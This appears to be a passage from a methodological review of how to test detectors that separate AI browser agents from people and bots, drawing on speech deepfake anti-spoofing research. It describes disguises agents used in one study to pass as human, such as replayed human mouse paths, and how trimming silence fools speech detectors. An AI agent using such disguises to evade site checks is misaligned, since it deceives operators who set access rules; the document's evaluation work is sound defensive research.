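
The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which never run the code that records behaviour. Connection details and headers did not separate the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents well, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from either type of data. Behaviour separated all of them, but the classifier needs time to observe it. After a visitor's first three requests, its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, averaged a little over 60% across the classes.

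The perfect score probably depends a good deal on the test site. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in all 30 of their runs, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button. The classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had reached, so it could use habits that might disappear on another site or with another prompt. All 30 people also used the researchers' laptop, to protect their privacy. Removing the features most likely to reveal the device or network made little difference, but behaviour alone was enough for a perfect score.

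The test also has the same weakness as the early speech tracers, because every agent in it appeared in the training data and the classifier has no "none of these" option. It would have to assign a new agent to a class it knows, possibly "human". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold out any agent version or configuration.

### Proving that a language model is involved

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, consider a service whose operator welcomes agents but wants to keep out cheap scripts that flood it with junk. They count a visit as an agent visit if a language model's output is used to interpret information, select an action or produce a response, regardless of the browser or automation tool. Kang and colleagues count every visit from Browser Use as an agent visit, but Xu and Li also had scripts operate Browser Use with no model making the choices, and they labelled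 those visits as bots.

Xu and Li's first method reverses the CAPTCHA. The service sends a long invented report, usually about 800 words, and asks a question such as which of two receptors had the higher measured value. Software writes the report from a hidden table of facts, so it can check the answer with little computation. Eight language models answered 96.5% of their questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) per question. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4%, but they were a weak test because neither was written to exploit the templates behind the reports. Xu and Li warn that the templates must stay secret and change regularly.

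Their second method classifies visits from browser details and behaviour. Twelve people, several bots and three kinds of agent did three shopping tasks, making 720 visits in total. The researchers trained four classifiers on two tasks and tested them on the third, with different people in the test data. Average accuracy was 95.8%, and the best classifier labelled all 600 test visits correctly. The others' only mistakes were confusing bots with agents. However, only four people supplied the human test visits, and the same kinds of bot and agent appeared in training and testing. The results are good evidence that detectors can transfer between shopping tasks, but little evidence of how well they recognise new kinds of agent.

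Xu and Li also explain why a valid identity does not prove that a visitor is a model. A signed message can show which company's agent a visitor claims to be, but a script could use the same credentials. Their proposed scoring rule does not fully follow this reasoning, because it gives a verified declaration the maximum score of 100, the same as passing a challenge. A client could also use a model to pass one challenge and a script to do everything else, so the label "agent" may be accurate for only some of its steps.

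### A labelling scheme for a paid survey

A company that pays for people's opinions needs a narrower claim than "the detector recognises agents". One workable version is that the detector flags a response when software both chose and entered at least one of the answers, and passes it when a person chose them all. The tester then labels each answer separately:

| How the answer came about | Label |
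|---|---|
| A person chooses and enters it, with or without a screen reader or dictation | Human |
| A person tells an agent exactly which answer to enter | Human, entered by software |
| An agent reads the question, then chooses and enters an answer | Agent |
| A script enters a fixed or random answer | Bot |
| A person copies in a chatbot's answer | Outside the claim, reported separately |
| A person answers a second time under another name | Human, ineligible |

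The last row is the survey equivalent of a non-target trial. The agent detector should pass this person, and another check should reject the response. The copied answer needs its own row because the survey company does not want it, but it may involve no automated browsing for a detector to find.

For mixed sessions, the tester can adapt the PartialSpoof rule and label the whole session as agent if an agent chose and entered even one answer. Logging in, solving a CAPTCHA and moving between pages do not affect the label. For example, a session is labeled agent if a person solves the CAPTCHA and an agent then answers the questions, but human if an agent finds the survey and a person answers everything. If a script and an agent both enter answers, the session is labeled agent, and the tester still marks the script's answers.

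Suppose a test has 200 sessions of 20 questions each. People answer everything in 150 sessions, agents answer everything in 10, and in the other 40 the agent answers five questions. Counted by session, 25% of the test is agent work, but counted by answer, only 10% is (400 of 4,000). A reader can't tell from the session figures alone whether a detector catches only fully automated sessions or also those with five delegated answers. The tester should therefore publish the detection rate for mixed sessions separately, grouped by the number of answers the agent gave.

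### Does it matter who acts, or whether the act is authorised?

One objection is that websites are wrong to focus on whether a visitor is automated. A person's shopping agent may do exactly what its owner wants, while people paid to write fake reviews do harm without automation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about speech in *Partially Edited Audio*. A podcaster who discloses a corrected word and a fraudster who alters a voice on a call may use the same editing technique. They conclude that whether an edit is "fake" depends on disclosure, consent and what the listener is relying on.

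For a shop, the objection is largely right, and the Amazon and Perplexity dispute was more about permission than detection. Zhang and colleagues point out that none of these conditions is visible in the sound wave, and a mouse movement reveals no more about permission. Two parties can also disagree about permission, as when a survey respondent authorises an agent that the survey company forbids. Still, a site that lets agents browse but not buy needs a detector to tell which visits are from agents before it can apply its rule. Xu and Li's access rule treats the two questions separately, letting a visitor proceed only if the evidence of a language model is strong enough and the visitor has permission for that particular action.

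A survey company pays for human opinions, so an agent's answers are not what it paid for, even if the respondent gave permission. A test for such a company should label each answer by who chose it and record permission in a separate column, so that a shop can reuse the data with a different rule about whom to admit.

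## Collecting human and agent data without giving the label away

Recording examples of humans and agents can add differences that aren't part of how the tester defined the two classes. Suppose every human visit in a dataset comes from a phone and every agent visit from a laptop. A detector could label every visit correctly by checking the screen size, but it would then mislabel a person who visited from a laptop. Screen size is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset because of how people collected the data. The best-documented shortcut in speech anti-spoofing is silence.

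### Silence in the 2019 data

In the ASVspoof 2019 data for synthetic and converted voices, real recordings began and ended with more silence than most of the fakes. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, found that the median silence at the start of recordings in the evaluation set was 0.77 seconds for real recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, tested how well a detector could work from this difference alone. They trained a small neural network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its EER on the evaluation set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

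They then trained three larger networks, of types common in published detectors, on full recordings and on recordings with the silence trimmed from both ends. The development set contained the same attacks as the training data, but most attacks in the evaluation set were new.

| Network | Development EER, full | Development EER, trimmed | Evaluation EER, full | Evaluation EER, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
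| ResNet | 7.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without silence, the networks could still detect most of the attacks they had trained on, but their error rates on the evaluation set more than tripled. Silence had therefore helped most with new attacks, which the evaluation set is meant to test. The error rate of RawNet2, an official baseline in the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% after training on trimmed speech. Müller and colleagues also gave the three networks the length of the silence as an extra input, which made no difference, probably because the networks were already extracting it from the audio.

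### Why the fakes had less silence

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, trace the difference to how the fakes were made. The text given to a speech synthesiser contains no pause before the first word or after the last, and developers usually trim silence from synthesisers' training recordings. A voice converter keeps the pauses in the real speech it alters.

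One test scored each recording by its share of silence, without using a detector. The EER was below 8% for every synthesiser in the evaluation set, and 0.2% for two of them. For the three voice converters it was between 46% and 48%, which is close to guessing. An average over all attacks would hide this difference.

They also cut the silence out of the recordings, including pauses between words. When they did this only to the test recordings, the EER of AASIST, a well-known detector, rose from 1.6% to 23.8%. Retraining AASIST on speech without silence lowered its EER only to 21.0%. Against one modern synthesiser, the EER rose from 1.2% to 51.3% and was still 45.6% after retraining. AASIST had been recognising this synthesiser almost entirely by the lack of pauses in its recordings.

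Silence can still be useful evidence. A real pause contains breathing, faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may not reproduce well. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out the speech and kept only the silence, another detector still reached an EER of 6.2%, compared with 1.1% on complete recordings. The length and position of the pauses explained part of this result, but the sound inside them helped to catch converted voices, whose pauses were of normal length. So a tester has to separate the sound in a pause, which can show how someone made the recording, from the pause's length, which often shows only how someone edited it.

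### The replay data had the opposite flaw

*Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Chettri, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) had already reported a silence shortcut in the 2019 replay data. The same kind of network did better on the last four seconds of a recording (an EER of 6.0%) than on the first four (10.8%). The team listened to the recordings the network was most confident about and found that replayed speech tended to end with more silence than real speech, the reverse of the pattern for synthetic voices.

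They removed the final silence from the test recordings, the training recordings, or both, and measured the equal error rate (EER) on the development set each time. The two baselines in the table are simpler statistical models adapted from the organisers' own.

| Silence removed from | Neural network | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Test recordings | 19.8% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
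| Training recordings | 11.2% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Both | 12.9% | 41.1% | 58.7% |

The second row shows what an attacker could gain by cutting the silence off the end of a replayed recording. It understates how much the network could learn from the rest of the sound, because after retraining the EER was 12.9%, though that is still twice the original figure. The baselines performed far worse when trained without silence, and two of them did worse than guessing.

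The challenge alone could not have exposed this flaw. The same network had an EER of 5.8% on the official evaluation set, presumably because those recordings came from the same process and had the same extra silence. Chettri and colleagues reported the problem to the organisers.

### The hidden test in 2021

As a check in the next edition, the organisers used speech-detection software to remove everything but the speech from some of the test recordings, then mixed the trimmed files in with the normal ones. Participants did not know about the trimmed files, and their scores on them did not count towards the ranking.

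Liu and colleagues report that the ten best systems did worse in all three tasks when the silences were cut from the recordings. In the telephone and deepfake tasks, the loss was larger for synthetic speech than for converted speech, as the pattern of silence would predict. Playing a recording back does not change how long its pauses last, so in the replay task the systems had probably been using the sound of the room and the equipment during the pauses. The organisers consider that sound a legitimate cue, although an attacker could remove it, but they say the length of silence should not be a cue.

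They also scored recordings by the proportion of frames without speech, a measure that ignores the voice completely. This score gave an EER of 24.98% on real and fake speech from the 2019 collection. When they compared the same real speech with fakes from two other collections, the EER fell to 9.19%, which would be a respectable result for a real detector. But the score also separated the 2019 real speech from the real speech in those two collections, with EERs of 11.9% and 14.0%. Much of its apparent ability to detect fakes therefore came from differences between the collections. When they pooled all the sources, its EER was 37.6%.

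### Trimming the silence does not settle the matter

One response is to trim the silence from every recording and continue as before. Elabid and Arar tested how well conclusions drawn from untrimmed recordings hold up after trimming. Many recent detectors start from a large speech model that processes sound through a stack of layers, and researchers often train a small classifier on each layer to find out which one holds the most useful evidence. Elabid and Arar did this for the 12 layers of WavLM Base, with and without silence, and compared the two rankings of layers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

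On the 2019 evaluation set, tau was 0.58 after light trimming and between 0.36 and 0.48 after stricter trimming. The first layer fell from sixth place to last, and its EER rose from 3.2% to 16.0%. The best layer stayed the same after light trimming but moved up by one after the strictest. A researcher looking for traces of fake speech in the model's layers would therefore get a partly different answer depending on how much silence was trimmed.

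They also trained and tested each classifier in all four combinations. These are the EERs for layer 4:

| | Tested on full recordings | Tested on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on full recordings | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained on trimmed recordings | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The first classifier depended heavily on silence, but the second hardly did. The bottom right figure is probably the fairest estimate of how well this layer detects fakes from the speech alone.

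The shortcut can also point to the wrong class on other data. In-the-Wild is a collection of internet recordings of public figures in which the fakes start with more silence than the real speech. A classifier given only silence measurements had an EER of 18.8% on the 2019 data and 49.2% on In-the-Wild. Training and testing the layer 4 classifier on trimmed speech lowered its EER on In-the-Wild from 18.3% to 15.1%. That fits the idea that relying on silence had caused some of its errors, but the collection has only 54 speakers in each class, so the difference could be chance.

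Trimming also leaves some of the cue behind. After light trimming of the 2019 recordings, a classifier using only the remaining silence still had an EER of about 33% to 36%. Stricter trimming removes more silence but starts to cut into quiet speech. At the strictest setting, a typical real recording lost more than half its length.

The organisers of ASVspoof 5 trimmed the silence and evened out the loudness in their evaluation data but not in their training data, according to *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026). A detector can therefore still learn to rely on silence and loudness in training, although they will no longer help it in the evaluation. Adding this training data to the 2019 data widened the difference in silence between real and fake speech, so more data would not have fixed the problem.

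Another difference remained after the trimming. *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) reports that the real and fake utterances in ASVspoof 5 also differ in what the speakers say, and that detectors can exploit this. Anyone collecting new data should expect more than one shortcut.

### The Munich study of browser agents

Choudhary and colleagues collected their human and agent sessions in very different ways.

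| Class | Source | What the visitor did | What the researchers had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Over 14,000 sessions from a public dataset | Solved visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse | Pointer position and button state over time |
| Agent | 1,025 sessions of Claude driving Chrome through Playwright | Ten other tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia and dragging objects | Browser events with timestamps |
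| Bot | 5,000 simulated examples | Nothing | Feature values drawn from assumed distributions |

Each session yielded up to 17 measurements of behaviour, such as the rate of mouse events and how long each click lasted, and seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the session contained any typing.

The detectors described earlier, which the researchers trained only on people and bots, classified up to 39.1% of agent sessions as human. The researchers trained these detectors themselves, on CAPTCHA sessions and simulated bots, so the figure does not estimate how many agents get past commercial bot detectors.

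They then added agents as a third class and trained on equal numbers from each class, keeping 15% of the data for testing. Three types of model, each trained on ten different random splits, identified every agent in every test. Each test had only about 154 agent sessions, so the researchers calculated that a perfect result on one test is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 97.6%.

Finally, they tested the detectors against agents with increasingly elaborate disguises:

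| Level | Disguise | Sessions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1,025 | 100% |
| 2 | Curved mouse paths, random delays, clicks of human length | 150 | 100% |
| 3 | Mouse paths from a neural network trained on human ones | 300 | 100% |
| 4 | The same, with small tremors and human-like timing | 300 | 100% |
| 5 | Replayed mouse paths of real people, with actions planned in advance to avoid pauses for thinking | 524 | 100% |

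The first level is weaker evidence than it looks because the detector had already trained on about 70% of its sessions. That level uses all 1,025 undisguised agent sessions, and the researchers drew their training data from the same set. The other four levels contain 1,274 new sessions, so the absence of misses there is real evidence. The paper also reports 22,990 predictions without an error, but these come from 2,299 sessions, each scored ten times by retrained detectors, which is much less evidence than 22,990 separate sessions would be.

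### What the perfect score could be measuring

The tasks differed, and the CAPTCHA sessions contain no typing or scrolling, so a detector could have learned that any session with typing comes from an agent. To prevent this, the researchers removed every measurement tied to typing, scrolling or the pauses between actions, along with all the yes-or-no facts. With the nine remaining measurements, all of mouse behaviour, the detectors still found every agent.

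This rules out the crudest version of the shortcut, but the two sets of mouse movements still aren't comparable, because someone solving a visual puzzle moves the mouse differently from someone filling in a form. The recorders also differed. The CAPTCHA data consisted of the mouse's state sampled at regular intervals, by default 240 times a second, and the researchers reconstructed clicks from it with their own software. The agent data contained events as the browser reported them. The rate of mouse events, one of the two measurements that were enough to identify every agent, could easily depend on which recorder produced the file.

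The results on the disguised sessions don't settle this. At level 5, the mouse paths came from real people and the clicks lasted as long as human clicks, yet the detectors still caught every session. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the missing raw mouse events described earlier, and add that Playwright issues the final click as a software command. Their explanation is plausible, but the disguised sessions presumably went through the same recorder as the plain ones, so a detector that had learned to recognise the recorder would also have caught them all.

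The researchers also name the absence of scroll-wheel events as a sign of automation, but the people in their data did not scroll either, so this dataset cannot show that wheel events separate people from agents. They describe the straightness of the mouse path as an indicator that is present in every agent session and almost no others, yet a classifier trained on it alone labelled every visitor an agent. This contradiction suggests that the processing of missing values should be checked.

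Choudhary and colleagues call the signal a trace of the automation software, not evidence of an AI reasoning, and say their detector identifies automation pipelines. An ordinary scripted bot that runs through Playwright should therefore leave the same trace as an agent, but the study had no such bots because it simulated its bots from assumed numbers. Xu and Li did record bots, including some that used the same tools as agents. Two of their four classifiers labelled 47 and 46 of 360 bot visits as agents, about 13% each.

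The Munich result would be much easier to interpret if people did the same ten tasks as the agents and the same recorder captured everyone's activity. The researchers recommend testing on people who do matching tasks.

### Studies that matched the tasks

The FP-Agent study by Wang and colleagues avoided most of these problems because its students and agents did the same tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum) and one script recorded them all. The researchers also gave every visitor a private copy of the site at a random address to keep stray crawlers from being recorded under the wrong label. The differences they found between human and agent typing and scrolling are therefore much more likely to be real.

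Even so, the students used their own computers, while the locally run agents ran on the researchers' three machines. A detector could partly learn to recognise those machines, particularly from the 418 features that describe the browser and computer. The people in Xu and Li's study also used their own devices. Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use one laptop, which ties the "human" label to that laptop instead.

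Missing values need care even when humans and agents do the same tasks. Wang and colleagues record −1 when they cannot calculate a measurement, such as typing speed for an agent that pasted its text. That −1 reflects real behaviour, but a recording script that failed in one browser would produce the same value, and a detector would mistake the fault for the behaviour of whoever used that browser.

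### How to audit a dataset for shortcuts

Rubio and colleagues set two conditions for a shortcut. The cue has to track the label in the training data, and the detector has to depend on it. A tester can check for the first by looking at the data, but checking for the second means changing the cue and watching what happens to the scores. For agent detection, the full check could go like this:

1. Record both classes in the same way. People and agents should do the same tasks on the same pages during the same weeks, with one script logging everything. People should do some sessions on the agents' machines, and agents that run locally should do some on the people's machines. Both groups also need the same instructions. If the agents' prompt names a flight to book and the people choose their own, the text they type gives the label away, much as the words did in ASVspoof 5.

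2. Test every feature by itself. The tester uses each recorded value as a score and calculates its EER, including dull ones such as session length, browser version, time of day and whether a value is missing. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation shows how far from 50% a useless feature can land by chance in a dataset of that size. It is also worth running the same test on two groups of people recruited in different ways. A feature that separates those groups says something about the recruitment, just as the share of silence separated one collection of real speech from another.

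3. Decide whether each strong feature is a fair cue. An agent that scrolls in jumps really does behave differently from a person, so a low EER does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. The tester should ask whether the difference would survive on another website, or if the person and the agent swapped computers. It is best to write down the answer before seeing how removing the feature changes the results, because by then there is a temptation to defend a good score.

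4. Remove the doubtful cue and compare all four combinations of training and testing with and without it. If the error rises only when the cue is missing from the test data, the detector was relying on it but could have learned something else. If the error stays high after retraining, the remaining evidence is weak. A test on altered data alone cannot tell these cases apart, as the replay experiments showed.

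5. Swap the cue between the classes. Zhang and colleagues attached silence to fake speech and found that it could mislead detectors. A web tester could ask people to use a browser that Playwright has opened, with their own hands on the mouse. If the detector labels them as agents, it is reacting to the browser's settings and not to who is moving the mouse. The change must leave the real evidence intact. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to recordings, and the error cost of one detector rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.2 or more when they did this to the fakes alone. But that detector takes in only about four seconds of audio, so padding at the front may have pushed most of the speech out of its input.

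6. Run the one-feature tests again on the cleaned data, then retest the detector. Trimming silence left enough of it to give an EER well below 50%, and other shortcuts may become visible only after the largest one has gone. The report on the test should give the error rates before and after each change.

The most informative step for the Munich study would be to have a few dozen people do the ten tasks in Chrome with the researchers' own event logger, then score their sessions with the existing detector, without retraining it. This would also be fairly inexpensive. If the detector labels the sessions as human, the automation-software explanation becomes much stronger. If it labels many of them as agents, the perfect score came at least partly from the CAPTCHAs or the recorder.

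## Testing on attacks the detector has never met

Recording people and agents under the same conditions removes many false cues, but a detector trained on good data can still fail against fakes from a tool absent from that data. Deployed detectors constantly face such tools, because developers keep releasing new speech synthesisers and agents. The speech challenges show that a detector's success on known attacks is a poor predictor of its success on new ones.

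### The hardest attack depends on the detector

In 2015, the runner-up's detector was nearly perfect on four of the five unknown attacks but did badly on the fifth, MaryTTS. If the organisers had left MaryTTS out, researchers could reasonably have concluded that new attacks were hardly a problem. MaryTTS used an old method, while one of the hardest attacks in 2019 was a modern neural synthesiser, so researchers can't tell from an attack's age how hard it will be to detect.

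In ASVspoof 5, which attacks were hardest also depended on how the teams had built their detectors. MaryTTS, which the organisers label A19, was again the hardest attack for entries that used only the supplied data. A21 and A29 were the easiest of the eight attacks that Wang and colleagues examined closely. Both are recent "zero-shot" synthesisers, which copy a voice from a short sample without training on that speaker.

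In the open condition, where most strong entries used pre-trained models, MaryTTS was one of the easiest attacks. The hardest was A28, a voice cloner called YourTTS that anyone can download with the free Coqui toolkit. The minimum DCF for A28 was 0.33, on a scale where accepting every recording scores 1. YourTTS came out in 2022, two years before the challenge.

The reversal probably happened because MaryTTS plays back pieces of real recordings and so lacks the vocoder traces found in many other fakes. Detectors trained only on the supplied fakes had probably learnt to rely on those traces. A model that has processed huge amounts of real speech may detect the odd joins and rhythm instead. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it does not explain why YourTTS is difficult.

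The ranking of the three best entries in the closed condition also varied by attack. This isn't visible in an overall figure, so a tester should publish a result for each attack. An operator who mostly worries about one kind of fake might be better off with the detector that placed third overall.

### Good results at home, poor results elsewhere

Unseen attacks within one dataset still share a lot with the training data, because the same organisers made them from the same collection of recordings. A cross-dataset test removes this advantage. The table gives the EERs of four leading ASVspoof 5 teams that took such a test, listed by their anonymous codes. Each source supplied 3,000 real and 3,000 fake recordings.

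| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild (internet recordings) | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

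T43 did best of the four on the internet recordings and worst on the 2019 data, so one outside dataset is not enough to rank detectors. The 2019 results are also surprising because the fakes are old, yet systems built five years later did far worse than the winner of the 2019 challenge. That winner had an EER of 0.22% on the full set, probably partly because of the silence in the recordings. A cross-dataset test changes the speakers, microphones and attacks together, so it cannot show which of them caused the errors.

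Wang and colleagues trained a detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data and tested each version on 14 datasets. The lowest EER on In-the-Wild was 2.0%, but no version got below 21.7% on Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs. No version averaged below 11% across the 14 datasets.

Masoudi Nezhad and Karimian (2026), in *Robust Spoofed Speech Detection via Temporal Pyramid Modeling*, report a similar gap with a newer design. On the partly fake recordings of PartialSpoof, their detector had an EER of 3.9%, but 24.0% when they trained it on DiffSSD, a collection of wholly synthetic speech.

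### The In-the-Wild warning and what happened next

The first prominent warning came from Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*. They rebuilt twelve published detector designs, trained them on the 2019 data and tested them on its official evaluation set and on In-the-Wild, a new 37.9-hour collection. They cut the fakes from 219 public video and audio files openly advertised as deepfakes, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. They found real speech by the same 58 celebrities and politicians, matching the style and background noise as closely as they could.

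RawGAT-ST, the best detector on the 2019 data, went from an EER of 1.2% on that data to 37.2% on In-the-Wild. One version of LCNN, a common design, went from 6.4% to 65.6%. An EER above 50% means the detector tends to give fakes higher scores than real speech. Silence is one cause, because it is associated with the opposite class in In-the-Wild from the 2019 data.

Müller and colleagues then retrained RawNet2, the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild, on all of the 2019 data. This added the 11 attacks missing from the original training data, but the EER fell only from 33.9% to 33.1%. They point out that all the 2019 data, whatever the attack, come from one studio collection.

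Pre-trained models have since done much better. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) trained detectors on the 2019 data alone. The error rate on In-the-Wild was 13.4% with a 300-million-parameter speech model and 4.8% with a one-billion-parameter model. By 2026 the best published error rates were around 2%.

That is real progress, but In-the-Wild has been public since 2022 and no longer works well as a test of unfamiliar attacks. Lopez and colleagues chose one of their configurations partly for its In-the-Wild score. That configuration, which added artificial distortion and extra fakes of their own to the training data, had a lower EER than their plainest configuration on In-the-Wild (2.1% against 5.8%) but a higher one on a sample of the ASVspoof 5 test (19.3% against 10.9%).

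They also found that the 19.3% came from errors on real speech, some of it heavily compressed. The detector was nearly perfect on every attack. An EER cannot show this, so a tester should also fix a threshold and report false rejections and false acceptances separately for each new dataset.

### Harder, or only different?

A detector can do badly on new fakes because they are better made, with fewer traces for any detector to find, or because they have plenty of traces but not the ones the detector has learnt. In *Harder or Different?*, Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024) separate these two causes with simple arithmetic.

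Write E(D → D′) for the EER of a detector trained on dataset D and tested on dataset D′. The loss from moving to the new data is E(D → D′) − E(D → D). To split it, the researchers train a second detector of the same design on D′ and test it on recordings from D′ that they kept back. Its EER, E(D′ → D′), shows how hard the new data are for a detector that has had a chance to learn from them. Adding and subtracting that number leaves the loss unchanged:

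E(D → D′) − E(D → D) = [E(D′ → D′) − E(D → D)] + [E(D → D′) − E(D′ → D′)]

The left-hand bracket is the "harder" part, which remains even after training on the new data. The right-hand bracket is the "different" part, which training on the new data would remove. (The paper prints the formula with the signs reversed, but its tables follow the version here.)

Müller and colleagues trained four detectors on 80% of the 2019 data, after trimming the silence from both ends of every recording. They tested them on the remaining 20%, cut down to quarter-second clips, on two of the 2021 collections, and on In-the-Wild. The table gives results for RawNet2 and for a detector built on the pre-trained model wav2vec 2.0, in percentage points of EER. The figures are averages over five training runs, so they do not always add up exactly.

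| New data | Detector | Total loss | Harder | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-second clips | RawNet2 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| Quarter-second clips | wav2vec 2.0 | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 2021 telephone | RawNet2 | 15.3 | −0.6 | 15.9 |
| 2021 telephone | wav2vec 2.0 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| 2021 deepfake | RawNet2 | 18.1 | −2.2 | 20.3 |
| 2021 deepfake | wav2vec 2.0 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild | RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
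| In-the-Wild | wav2vec 2.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

The results on short clips show that the method can identify a hard problem. Quarter-second clips contain little evidence, and RawNet2 did badly on them even after training on such clips. The wav2vec 2.0 detector lost 30.3 points on In-the-Wild, but training the same design on In-the-Wild eliminated all but 0.1 points of that loss. RawNet2's −6.4 means that, with matching training data, it did better on In-the-Wild than it had on the 2019 data.

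The "harder" part is probably underestimated, though. The test recordings from D′ come from the same generators as its training recordings, so E(D′ → D′) measures error on known attacks. Any shortcut in D′ lowers that error further. In-the-Wild, for example, consists of short clips cut from longer files, and if the researchers split it by clip, pieces of the same video could be in both the training and test sets. So the table shows that detectors can learn new fakes from examples, but not that they could have detected those fakes beforehand. The 2021 telephone data contain the same attacks as the 2019 data, so the "different" part there comes from the phone lines.

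Müller and colleagues conclude that adding capacity, meaning more parameters, is unlikely to fix the problem. A larger model can find fainter patterns, which helps with harder fakes, but it still learns them from the same training fakes. Lopez and colleagues compared a billion-parameter model with a 300-million-parameter one on ten test sets, and the larger model was ahead on average only because it did so much better on In-the-Wild. Its average EER was 3.6%, against 4.3% for the smaller model, but without In-the-Wild the smaller model was slightly ahead, by 3.2% to 3.5%. Pre-training on a lot of real speech clearly helps, but the added benefit of size depends on the test.

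### More generators or more data

If detectors miss new attacks mostly because those attacks differ from the ones in training, training data should cover more kinds of fake. Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*, tested this with a single detector design. They first trained it on between 1% and 100% of each of two large datasets, keeping the set of generators the same. On outside data, the versions trained on one dataset mostly did best with 20% of it, and those trained on the other did best with 10% or 20%. Beyond those amounts, more examples of the same fakes seem to have made the detector more specialized to them.

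They then built a small training set with 1,000 fakes from each of 53 generators and 10,000 real recordings. They compared detectors trained on it with detectors trained on four full datasets, testing them on three outside collections: In-the-Wild, VoiceWukong, and FSW, which gathers real and fake speech from social media.

| Training data | Utterances | Generators | Average EER |
|---|---|---|---|
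| Mixed set | 63,000 | 53 | 13.0% |
| Speechfake-BD | 704,862 | 30 | 17.5% |
| Spoofceleb | 2,540,421 | 10 | 19.7% |
| CD-ADD | 106,563 | 5 | 21.7% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 182,357 | 8 | 27.9% |

The mixed set did best with a fortieth as much data as Spoofceleb. But it combined fakes from four separate collections, with different speakers, recordings and processing, so some of the benefit may come from that variety rather than from the number of generators. The number of generators alone does not explain the other rows, since ASVspoof 5 has more generators than CD-ADD and did worse. The 2022 result also suggests that variety matters, because adding 11 attacks made from the same studio recordings did not help.

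Even the mixed set left a large gap. Its EER was 2.1% on In-the-Wild, but 17.6% on FSW and 19.5% on VoiceWukong.

For agent detection, this suggests recording more agents on more machines rather than more visits from each agent. FP-Agent recorded 1,000 visits from each of seven agents. Recording 100 visits from each of 70 agents would give the same total and probably train a better detector, though it would take far more work to set up.

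### What the 2026 agent studies held out

Few of the agent studies tested on agents absent from the training data. Kang and colleagues did not, and their six agents are less varied than they look, because three of them (AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use) ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini.

To test FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues split their visits at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so each agent appeared in both parts. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.999 from behaviour alone, but they state that it is not designed to identify unseen agents. When they trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the other, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Part of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a website than mistaking an agent for a person.

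Adding browser details brought F1 back up to between 0.93 and 0.97, but those details partly identify the researchers' own machines, so the scores may not hold on other devices. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that on the same data a simple classifier's AUC fell from 0.980 to 0.618 after the researchers held out whole devices. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen agent visit as more agent-like than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would score 0.5.

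*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test, although its classifier was built to identify which language model drives an agent, and the study involved no human visitors. Fourteen models looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon through the same harness, the software that shows the page to the model and turns its replies into clicks. When the training data included every model, the classifier identified the easiest one with an F1 score of 96%.

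They then left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could recognise its visits as coming from an unknown model. Most AUCs were above 0.60, only a little better than guessing. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when known, scored below 0.5 in three of the four sets of tasks, and as low as 0.38. GPT-5.4 was only the third easiest to identify when known, but had the highest AUC when left out, 0.84. As in the 2015 speech challenge, the ranking on known cases did not carry over to unknown ones.

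The harness affected detection as much as the model did. When Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the models in a second harness, Browser Use, a classifier trained on visits from the first did little better than chance. Training on visits from both brought F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A test that holds out models but uses only one harness can therefore make a detector look much better than it is.

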